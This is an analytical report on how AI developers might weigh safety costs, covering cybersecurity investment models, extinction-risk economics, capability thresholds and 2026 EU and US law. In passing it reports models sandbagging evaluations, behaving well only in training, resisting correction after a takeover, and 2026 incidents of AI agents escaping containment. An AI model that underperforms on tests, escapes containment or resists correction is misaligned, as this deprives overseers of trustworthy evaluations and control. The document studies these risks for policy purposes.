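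The result depends on how quickly risk falls as spending rises. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) restates the original assumption that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. *SECAdvisor* (2023) cites later work that links the limit to a stronger condition, log-convexity, which means that each extra dollar never removes a larger fraction of the remaining risk than the one before.

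The extreme case shows where the 37 percent comes from. Suppose that every dollar removes the same fraction k of the remaining risk, so that S(z) = v × e^(−kz). At the best level of spending, the ratio of spending to expected loss works out as

$$\frac{z}{vL} = u e^{-u}, \quad \text{where } u = kz$$

This ratio is greatest when u is 1, and there it equals 1/e.

A delay doesn't fit the condition well. Suppose the $300 billion harm has a 1 percent chance of happening, so the expected loss is $3 billion and the limit is $1.1 billion. The $1.56 billion delay is over the limit, but if it cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.4 percent, it would prevent $1.8 billion of expected loss and be worth paying for. The two answers conflict because Gordon and Loeb assumed that spending can rise a dollar at a time, whereas half a delay may achieve nothing if the new security system takes the full six weeks to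 install. The limit is more useful for spending that a developer can adjust gradually, such as the number of people checking alerts. It also covers only the company's own loss, so it would be very low for a developer with a small s.

Other assumptions produce very different advice. In the version of the model in *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012), the best spending is zero for systems that are either very safe or very vulnerable, because protecting a nearly indefensible system costs too much. A developer with such a vulnerable system could also choose not to release it. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who rationally chooses how much to invest. A defender may then find it worthwhile to spend up to the full loss L, far more than 37 percent of the expected loss. This model seems better suited to theft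 of model weights, where the attackers may be skilled and well funded. The 37 percent figure is therefore a poor reason for a frontier developer to refuse a large security cost.

### When spending does not buy safety

None of these rules helps a developer that is wrong about Δp, because it can spend $1.56 billion on safety without reducing the risk. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe several ways alignment work can fail or backfire. Some of it may be "safety-washing", done more to look safe than to reduce risk. A method may also work on current systems but fail on more capable ones, and its early success may persuade people to drop other precautions.

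Alignment work makes things worse if it moves a model into the "dangerous valley", where the model is safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but too dangerous for society. A developer will not release a model so unsafe that the company itself expects to lose from the release, and a very safe model does little harm.

The break-even formulas show how wide the valley can be. Suppose that releasing a model is worth $3 billion both to its developer and to society, before counting a possible $300 billion harm. The developer would bear a tenth of that harm, so it gains from release if the probability of the harm is below 10 percent (3 ÷ 30), while society gains only if it is below 1 percent (3 ÷ 300). Now suppose that alignment work lowers the risk from 12 percent to 5 percent. The developer would have kept the model back at 12 percent, so society faced no risk from its release.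 After the work, the developer releases the model, and society takes on $15 billion of expected harm in return for a $3 billion benefit. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the work with a 7-point cut in risk, worth $21 billion.

A developer should therefore work out Δp by comparing what it would do with and without the safeguard, including whether it would release the model. The valley is a weaker objection when the developer would have released the model anyway, because the work then removes 7 points of risk. The valley is also a reason not to stop halfway, since further work that brought the risk below 1 percent would make the release worthwhile for everyone. Guest and colleagues think that alignment work is very beneficial overall if others guard against these problems. They suggest licences that let a regulator block a release, and strong security so that reckless actors can't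 steal a model and release it. They also note that a developer may misjudge the risk and enter the valley unknowingly, and that the same problem arises when it decides whether to start or continue training.

### What evidence a developer could have

Tests usually measure one step on the way to a harm, and the developer has to estimate the rest. Anthropic's first classifiers, for example, cut the success rate of jailbreaks by about 95 percent, to 4.4 percent. If there were a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that required a successful jailbreak, Δp would be about 0.95 points if the attacker tried only once. But if a determined attacker made 50 independent attempts, each with a 4.4 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 89 percent of the time, and Δp would be much smaller. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can ban users who keep trying, so the true Δp probably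 lies between these two estimates. A developer would learn more from testing how long a skilled and persistent team takes to succeed than from the success rate of single attempts.

Outsiders can make such evidence more credible. Guest and colleagues recommend external auditors, who have less reason than the developer to conclude that a system is safe to release. They also want evidence that could expose a model that only behaves well during training. A developer planning a delay could list the weaknesses it expects to fix and have someone else test for them before and after. If the results barely change, the six weeks added little safety.

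The probability of the harm itself is much harder to estimate, because large AI accidents have been rare. Insurers are normally a good source for such estimates because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, but the economics publication EconoFact reports that they often lack reliable data on AI incidents and aren't confident that they could cover large losses.

HSE faces similar uncertainty because industrial disasters are also rare, so it expects a company to vary its assumptions and see whether the answer changes. It notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Suppose a developer estimates that the six-week delay would cut the risk by 0.3 points, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The best estimate falls short of society's 0.52, but the top of the range is well above it. Even with no extra weight on safety, HSE would not find this a compelling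 case for skipping the precaution. In an American negligence suit, the burden of proof would instead fall on the victims, who would have to show that the developer should have waited.

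## Does catastrophic risk justify costs that ordinary accounting would reject?

Catastrophic risk can justify very large safety costs, because even a small reduction in the chance of a vast disaster is worth more than most safeguards or delays cost. Economists' estimates of the highest acceptable extinction risk range from a fraction of 1 percent to more than a third, and much of the gap comes from how they value a year of life against extra wealth.

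### What changes when the harm is permanent

Ordinary accounting assumes that money can compensate for a loss. A manufacturer whose product injures someone can pay damages and fix the design. After human extinction, or a permanent loss of control over AI, nobody could pay compensation or receive it.

A permanent disaster also differs from a large accident that leaves survivors. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one in ten chance that everyone dies, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He adds that many people feel the two are different, which would lower the risk they accept. This feeling is reasonable because survivors of an accident can rebuild. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite evolutionary research that also supports more caution about risks that strike everyone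 at once.

Engineers normally learn from failures, but some failures leave no chance to apply the lesson. Growiec and Prettner argue that alignment has to succeed on the first critical try, because people could not switch off or reprogram an AI system that had taken control. Their argument applies only to a takeover. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI could still investigate and improve its monitoring.

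The first nuclear test had the same problem. Some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and no smaller accident could have settled the question. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) recounts that three of them studied it and found ignition very unlikely, but still called further work "highly desirable" in their report. The test proved them right in July 1945, but that doesn't show they had enough evidence beforehand.

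Waiting for information is worth more when a mistake is permanent. Suppose that releasing a model would bring society $3 billion, and that the developer thinks the chance of a $300 billion harm is equally likely to be zero or 1.6 percent. The expected harm is then $2.4 billion, so releasing the model now is worth $0.6 billion. If the developer first found out which figure was right, it could release a safe model and withhold a dangerous one, for an average gain of $1.5 billion. Waiting for the answer is therefore worth up to $0.9 billion, even if the model gets no safer in the meantime. If the harm were easy to reverse, the developer could learn by releasing the model, and waiting would be worth much less.

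### How much extinction risk is worth accepting

Jones imagines a planner who acts for everyone and chooses how long to run an AI system that speeds up economic growth but might kill everybody. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. If v is this ratio, g is the growth from another year of AI, and δ is the chance of extinction in that year, the planner continues as long as

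$$\delta \times v \leq g$$

With growth of 10 percent and a 1 percent risk, the planner continues because the gain is 10 percent of a year's consumption and the cost is 6 percent. At a 2 percent risk, the cost rises to 12 percent, which exceeds the gain, so the planner stops immediately.

As people get richer, v rises, and the planner eventually stops even at the lower risk. How soon depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If risk aversion is 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, but the chance of extinction over that time reaches one in three. If risk aversion is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

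Jones's fuller model has a one-time extinction risk when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept for different benefits.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
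| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth adds surprisingly little in the lower rows. With risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula gives life today a value of 6 and a life of unlimited consumption a value of 7, so a planner won't accept much risk to gain the difference. Longer lives justify more risk, because extra years don't lose their value as extra consumption does. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent.

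Growiec and Prettner get a much stricter answer. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and that takes over the main decisions in society. In their baseline, risk aversion is 1.5, a planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent. The planner accepts a one-off extinction risk only if it is below 0.28 percent, which one passage of the paper misprints as 0.0028 percent. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would accept the AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away.

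Their cutoff for a one-off risk moves a great deal with the assumptions:

| Growth with AI | Discount rate | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 1.5 | Risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 5% | 3% | 8.7% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 0.0002% |

Risk aversion matters far more than growth, and it determines whether a lower discount rate makes a planner more or less willing to accept risk. With risk aversion of 1, wealth never stops adding to welfare, so a patient planner will risk a lot for rapid growth. With higher risk aversion, ordinary growth would eventually make people nearly as well off as rapid growth would, so a patient planner has less reason to accept the risk.

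The 0.28 percent figure also depends on an assumption about how good life already is. In the baseline, welfare follows the formula

$$u = 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{C}}\right)$$

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. The published cutoffs imply that C is now about 47,000. That looks like an income in dollars, which would put the cost of survival at one dollar a year. At this level, people already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible welfare, so no amount of growth could justify a risk of even half a percent.

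A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption in Growiec and Prettner's baseline, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's ratio with Growiec and Prettner's other baseline assumptions raises the cutoff from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Jones's ratio is better supported because it comes from the values that American policymakers use for a life. Developers therefore shouldn't treat 0.28 percent as an established limit, though few people would call a 16 percent chance of extinction an ordinary business risk.

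### What a cut in risk is worth

A planner who can't stop AI may still pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life. At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person (0.01 × $10 million), more than a year's economic output per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, the $100,000 is roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

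Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He doesn't claim this was the right amount.

At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. The six-week delay in the earlier example, which cost $1.56 billion, would then break even if it cut the chance of losing them all by 1 in 2.2 million. The same delay had to cut the chance of a $300 billion harm by about 1 in 190 to break even. When the harm is extinction, the cost of a delay hardly matters to society, and the hard question is whether the delay reduces the risk at all.

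Jones also modeled spending that removes only part of the risk. His baseline has a 1 percent chance of extinction at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He concludes that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third, it was zero, typically because the risk was small or the money did little to reduce it.

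The 15.8 percent is too high by Jones's own value of life. Spending that much would cost each person about $134,000 over the decade and cut risk by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth only about $33,000. The cause seems to be mismatched units, since the model counts income in ten-year periods but values a life in single years of income. With matching units, the baseline answer would be to spend nothing, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. The simulations have the same problem.

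However, Jones's baseline assumptions are very pessimistic about how much safety spending reduces the risk. He assumes that spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, would cut the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. If 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years achieved the same cut, each person would pay $8,500 for a benefit worth $25,000. So Jones may be right that society should often spend at least 1 percent of GDP, but only if safety spending works much better, or the risk is much higher, than his baseline assumes.

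In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This calculation uses a risk aversion of 1, which the economists chose as the cautious case because higher values produce larger payments. Because it also assumes that the money removes the risk completely and that the economy grows at 30 percent a year, it is a poor guide to what anyone should spend today.

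They also report that the planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption a year on the very low risk estimate of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who puts the chance of doom below 0.01 percent. Their formula for that chance shows why the comparison misleads:

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 p_2 \left[p_3 + (1 - p_3)\, p_4\right]$$

To match LeCun's view, Growiec and Prettner assume a 50 percent chance that transformative AI arrives. They then assign a 1 percent chance to each of three further events: that the AI takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start, and, if they are not, that they go wrong later and it resists correction. This gives an overall risk of about 0.01 percent. But the 10 percent payment comes from a calculation that begins after the takeover, when the remaining risk is the chance that the AI's goals are wrong from the start or go wrong later, about 2 percent, so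 someone who shared LeCun's view today would pay far less.

### What one company should pay

Suppose a selfish company counts only the lives of its own 5,000 staff, at $10 million each, or $50 billion in total. The $1.56 billion delay then breaks even if it cuts the chance of extinction by 3.1 percentage points. If all American lives are counted at the same value, a cut of 1 in 2.2 million is enough. The company's leaders would die with everyone else, but their fear of death would justify the delay only if it reduced the risk by far more than the public would require.

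A company that takes its duty to others seriously should use the public's figure for the harm, but count only the reduction in risk that its own decision causes. That reduction may be small if a rival would release a similar model anyway. The company also can't afford everything the planner would spend. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than four times what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Jones notes that AI companies' actions have huge effects on other people and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. His results support public spending at least as strongly as they support sacrifice by one developer.

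A company's leaders may also be the wrong people to decide how much risk is acceptable. Growiec and Prettner worry that the choice will fall to a few politicians and chief executives who are much less averse to risk than most people. In their model, lowering risk aversion from 1.5 to 1 raises the acceptable chance of extinction from 0.28 percent to 45 percent, so one person's attitude to risk could completely change the answer.

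Häggström concludes that requiring consent from everyone a developer endangers can't work, because it would give each of eight billion people a veto over any large project. He wants democratic consent instead, from voters who understand the risks, and says that this doesn't exist now. Until it does, a developer has good reason to choose a stricter limit on risk than its leaders would accept for themselves.

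### The benefits lost through delay

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped draw wide attention to the risks of advanced AI, has made the most detailed case that caution can cause deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than people might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

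His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because they would keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

$$(1 - x) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be one in three.

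The 97 percent figure compares launching immediately with never launching, but a developer considering a safeguard usually chooses between launching now and launching later. Bostrom's timing model fits that choice better. When the initial risk is low, he usually finds it best to launch as soon as possible. At higher risks the best delay is typically a few years, or longer if safety work makes slow but useful progress. The delay is shorter if progress is very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Discounting the future by 3 percent a year lengthens the delay, while a better quality of life after the launch shortens it.

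Under many assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, but his analysis still supports accepting a delay once safety work can be tested on the finished system.

By a rough calculation, even a small cut in extinction risk can justify a short delay. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day of its launch. About 7.1 million people, or 0.09 percent of the world's population, would then die during a six-week delay. The delay would still save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.09 percentage points. A single commercial model would prevent far fewer deaths, so an even smaller cut in risk would justify delaying it.

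In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and, in present circumstances, abhorrent. A more specific objection is that Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. A LessWrong reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. The reply was that concern for children does favour waiting, but concern for parents favours speed. In his introduction to the online version, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that other important factors would affect the best timing.

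Jones's *A.I. Dilemma* also treats the choice as one between using AI and giving it up. Houlden's summary for readers outside economics, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends the analysis to include two realistic possibilities, economic growth without advanced AI and a pause for safety work. He found that growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risks, because people give up less by waiting.

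Delay harms some people more than others. Someone with a fatal illness may not live to benefit from a treatment that arrives two years late. Jones similarly argues that poor people may reasonably accept more risk than rich people because they gain more from each extra dollar. A developer that delays a medical model should count the losses from delay, but it can often reduce them by releasing the useful parts early and holding back only the dangerous ones.

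### When nobody knows the probability

All these calculations need a probability of disaster, and nobody has a reliable one. Growiec and Prettner list expert estimates from zero to almost 100 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Forecasters with good records on other subjects gave 0.38 percent.

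A precise estimate can also hide ignorance. If someone who knows nothing about the four probabilities in Growiec and Prettner's formula sets each at one half, the formula gives a 19 percent chance of doom. Adding another necessary step with a probability of one half would cut this to 9 percent. The result depends on how many steps the person divides the scenario into, so a developer can learn almost nothing from it.

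Häggström argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He thinks the risk is already well into double-digit percentages, though he accepts that others disagree. It makes sense to put the burden on developers because they create the risk and know the most about the model. But they shouldn't have to disprove every disaster a critic can imagine. Critics should at least describe how the model could cause the harm, so that someone can test the steps.

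A further problem is that expected-death calculations can give very small probabilities enormous weight. Häggström considers a model with a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which is high for one product. Including the 10 quadrillion people who might live in the future raises it to 10 billion. With still larger estimates of future populations, even a chance of 1 in 10³⁰ produces trillions of expected deaths, and by that reasoning crossing the street would seem indefensible. Philosophers compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists.

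In one of Growiec and Prettner's cases, the yearly chance of extinction never rises above one in a million. A planner who discounts the future by 3 percent pays about 1 percent of consumption to avoid this risk, while one who discounts by only 0.2 percent pays 78 percent. A sensible limit on safety costs shouldn't depend so heavily on the discount rate.

Longtermism is the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh very heavily in decisions today. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that democratic governments can't base their policy on this view because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. A developer can follow the same approach by counting only people alive now and ignoring risks for which nobody has evidence.

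Some of the difficulty remains even if future generations are left out, because the break-even cut in risk, 1 in 2.2 million, already counts only living Americans. No test could detect so small a change, and a delay might just as easily increase the risk by the same amount, for example by letting a more careless company take the lead. A developer therefore needs evidence that a measure reduces the risk by much more than the break-even formula requires.

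### Capability thresholds

Developers use capability thresholds rather than calculating the value of human survival before each release. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. It confines high costs to the few models and uses that could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe. Researchers can also partly test whether a model has reached a threshold, while nobody can determine the probability of disaster.

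Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework of 2023. It covered four areas:

- cybersecurity, such as breaking into protected systems
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- persuasion, which an AI system might use to get people to act for it
- autonomy, including the ability to copy itself elsewhere or carry out AI research

OpenAI rated a model's risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical. The highest of these became the model's overall rating, which determined whether OpenAI could release the model. A model rated low in three areas but critical in cybersecurity therefore counted as critical. This makes sense because danger in a single area is enough to cause a disaster. Anthropic and Google adopted similar frameworks.

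Concentrating on a few dangers keeps costs down. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, cover only a few dangers and add about 1 percent to computing costs. If the company guarded equally against every possible misuse, it would pay much more and refuse many more harmless requests.

Testing is the weak point. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover everything users will try, and that people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In its later framework, OpenAI listed sandbagging as a topic to study but did not yet test for it. Häggström concludes that these evaluations fundamentally don't work.

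He is right about reassuring results but goes too far about alarming ones. A model can hide an ability, but it can't complete a difficult hacking task without the skill to do it. Passing a well-designed test of dangerous skills is therefore good evidence that a model needs stronger safeguards, while failing one is much weaker evidence that it is safe. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for instance, OpenAI said only that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own. A cautious developer would set its thresholds somewhat below the level it fears and accept some false alarms.

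A model may answer questions about viruses better than most biologists, yet a beginner who follows its advice may still fail in the laboratory. Developers can test how much a model helps by giving it to a group of beginners and comparing their laboratory work with that of a group without it. If the model helped little, developers would have a reason to spend less on biological safeguards, but only until a more capable model arrived.

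Thresholds have another gap, because companies apply them to one model at a time while the risks add up across releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to every release. If each release carried a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total at 2 percent, each of the 35 would have to stay below about 0.06 percent, and the 2 percent limit would have to cover all companies' models combined.

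## When does the law make a high safety cost the better choice?

The law makes a high safety cost the better choice when avoiding that cost would probably lead to larger losses from fines, closed markets or lawsuits. As of December 2026, fines alone rarely exceed the cost of a long delay, but losses from a closed market can, and so can liability for harms that many victims can prove.

Law can penalise a developer that breaks the rules, shut its model out of a market, or make its rivals bear the same cost. Penalties and closures add two terms to the developer's own test:

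$$\Delta p \times s \times L + \pi F + \kappa M > C$$

As before, C is the cost of the safeguard and Δp × s × L is the developer's share of the harm it prevents. F is the fine for skipping the safeguard, and π is the added chance of having to pay it. M is the income the developer would lose if a government closed a market to it, and κ is the added chance of that closure. A rule that also applies to rivals lowers C instead, because customers can't leave for a competitor that skipped the safeguard.

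### Duties and penalties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since 2 August 2025. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the basic duties: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", have further duties under Article 55. They must assess and reduce the risks of developing their models, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

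California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

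New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the maximum penalties were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits from 2028. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

| Law | When it applies | Maximum penalty |
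|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of the preceding year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |

The state penalties are tiny for a frontier developer. Anthropic takes in $1 million roughly every eight minutes, at its third-quarter rate of about $1.3 billion a week. Amendments cut California's maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

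A small penalty may be enough to make a company publish a document, which costs little, but it is much too small to enforce an expensive promise. The penalty section in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) makes a large developer liable if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Suppose a company's framework promises to delay any model that fails a certain test. Breaking that promise could save $1.56 billion, the cost of the six-week delay in the earlier example, and the state would have to prove 1,560 separate violations to cancel out the saving. A company that never promised a delay could release on time without breaking a promise, so the law gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

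### What an EU fine can deter

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 percent of annual turnover for developers that break the rules intentionally or negligently, withhold information, or refuse the Commission access to a model. Anthropic's 2025 sales were $4.6 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*, so the maximum fine based on that year's turnover is about $138 million. The six-week delay costs 11 times as much. Even a company certain to receive the maximum fine would save money by skipping any delay longer than about four days.

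The fine is so small because it depends on last year's revenue, while the cost of a delay depends on this year's. Let a be the share of current revenue that a delay forgoes, and let G be current annual revenue divided by the preceding year's. The longest delay that the maximum fine would outweigh, in weeks, is

$$w = \frac{0.03 \times 52}{a \times G}$$

The example assumed that the new model would add 20 percent to revenue, so a is 0.2.

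| Current revenue compared with the preceding year | Longest delay the maximum fine would outweigh |
|---|---|
| The same | 7.8 weeks |
| 2 times | 3.9 weeks |
| 5 times | 1.6 weeks |
| 15 times | 0.5 weeks |

A 3 percent fine that was certain to be imposed would therefore justify the six-week delay at a company with steady sales. But Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about 15 times its revenue for 2025.

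However, the $138 million cap applies only to a fine decided in 2026, and a later fine could be much larger because Anthropic is growing fast. If "preceding" means the year before the Commission's decision, as it does in EU competition law, the cap on a fine in 2027 would depend on Anthropic's turnover for 2026. The company took in $11.6 billion from April to June and $16.95 billion from July to September. If the last quarter only matches the third, those nine months alone will bring in $45.5 billion, and the cap will be at least $1.37 billion, which is close to the cost of the delay.

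The chance of a fine then matters more than the cap. A 10 percent chance of a $1.37 billion fine has an expected cost of $137 million. To justify the $1.56 billion delay at those odds, the fine would have to be $15.6 billion, or 3 percent of a $520 billion turnover.

Several features of the law make the maximum fine unlikely. The European Commission has to weigh the gravity and duration of the offence and hear the company first, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer can also offer to fix the problem once the Commission raises it. Article 93 lets the Commission make such an offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This gets the safeguard installed, which is the main purpose of the law, but a company that expects such a settlement has less reason to pay for the safeguard in advance.

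Enforcement capacity is also limited. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that governments in general struggle to compete with companies for AI specialists, and that many of the audit methods regulators need are still immature.

The Commission had not fined anyone over the summer's AI hacking incidents by early December 2026, KultureGeek reported. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It later sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the hacking incidents. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, a Commission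 spokesperson said officials were still assessing the replies, while unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

Any case over those incidents would have to settle whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. Lawyers disagree about this, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face breach (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that reading, a developer that skips containment breaks the rules only if a model escapes and affects that market. Bloomberg's sources suggested a broader reading, in which the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The answer matters for safety costs because OpenAI's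 most expensive measures of 2026, such as isolating its research systems, apply to models inside the company.

### Losing access to a market

Losing access to a market can cost a developer far more than a fine, because the loss grows every day. The Commission's power to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93 began on 2 August 2026, as did its power to impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If the EU supplied a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, withdrawing all its models there would cost about $260 million a week. The loss would pass $138 million in under four days and $1.37 billion in just over five weeks. A 10 percent chance of losing that market for a year would have an expected cost of about $1.35 billion, nearly enough to justify the six-week delay without any fine.

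The threat is weaker if a developer is willing to defy the Commission. Article 93 lets the Commission request a withdrawal, and Article 101 punishes refusal with a fine under the same 3 percent cap, so a company could in theory pay the fine and keep selling. But few large companies would want an open conflict with a regulator in a market where they hope to sell for decades, so the request would probably influence them more than the fine.

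In the clearest real closure, the United States government used export controls instead of an AI safety law. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because officials feared that hostile users could jailbreak them. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company cut off everyone (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider controls that check users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Such controls might let a company keep its domestic customers during a similar ban.

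Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic's revenue that quarter averaged about $0.9 billion a week. If the two models supplied a fifth of that revenue, the suspension cost Anthropic roughly $480 million, more than three times the maximum EU fine based on 2025 turnover.

Because of the suspension, Anthropic also agreed to let federal authorities test new models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A developer that could have avoided the order with stronger protection against jailbreaks should include the lost sales when it estimates the value of that protection.

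But governments can also shut a company out of a market for being cautious. CNA reports that the Defense Department barred Anthropic as a supplier after the company refused to lift restrictions on military use of its models. According to Bove, the refusal covered surveillance and autonomous warfare. Legal risk can therefore count against a safeguard as well as for it, so a developer has to consider what each government is likely to punish. DW reported that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so customers who wanted the newest models could not easily switch to OpenAI.

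### Making rivals pay too

A law that applies to all developers removes the part of a safety cost that comes from losing ground to competitors. In the earlier example, losing customers to a rival nearly doubled the cost of the delay. If the law made every rival wait too, the developer would avoid that loss, and its break-even cut in risk would fall from about 9.7 percentage points to 5.2. The developer would also recover some of the missed sales later, because customers couldn't buy a similar model elsewhere in the meantime.

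Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 before it became law, although it would have preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. The endorsement made commercial sense as well as being good for safety. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law added little to its costs and forced less careful rivals to do some of the same work.

Current American laws do little to equalise safety costs between developers. SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a safety framework but leaves most of its content to the company. A developer that promises long delays and one that promises a few tests can both comply, and the careful one still loses customers to the other. The law would protect careful companies much more if it set a minimum standard for the safeguards themselves. Proposed waiting periods before release would set such a minimum for delays, though developers that arranged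 a wait among themselves could violate antitrust law.

### Liability to victims

Courts can impose much larger costs than regulators, because damages depend on the harm and have no 3 percent cap. In a negligence suit, the victims have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and thereby caused their loss. A developer can't rely on the defense that its rivals were equally careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Learned Hand, the judge who devised the B < PL formula, held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, even though most other tugs didn't carry radios.

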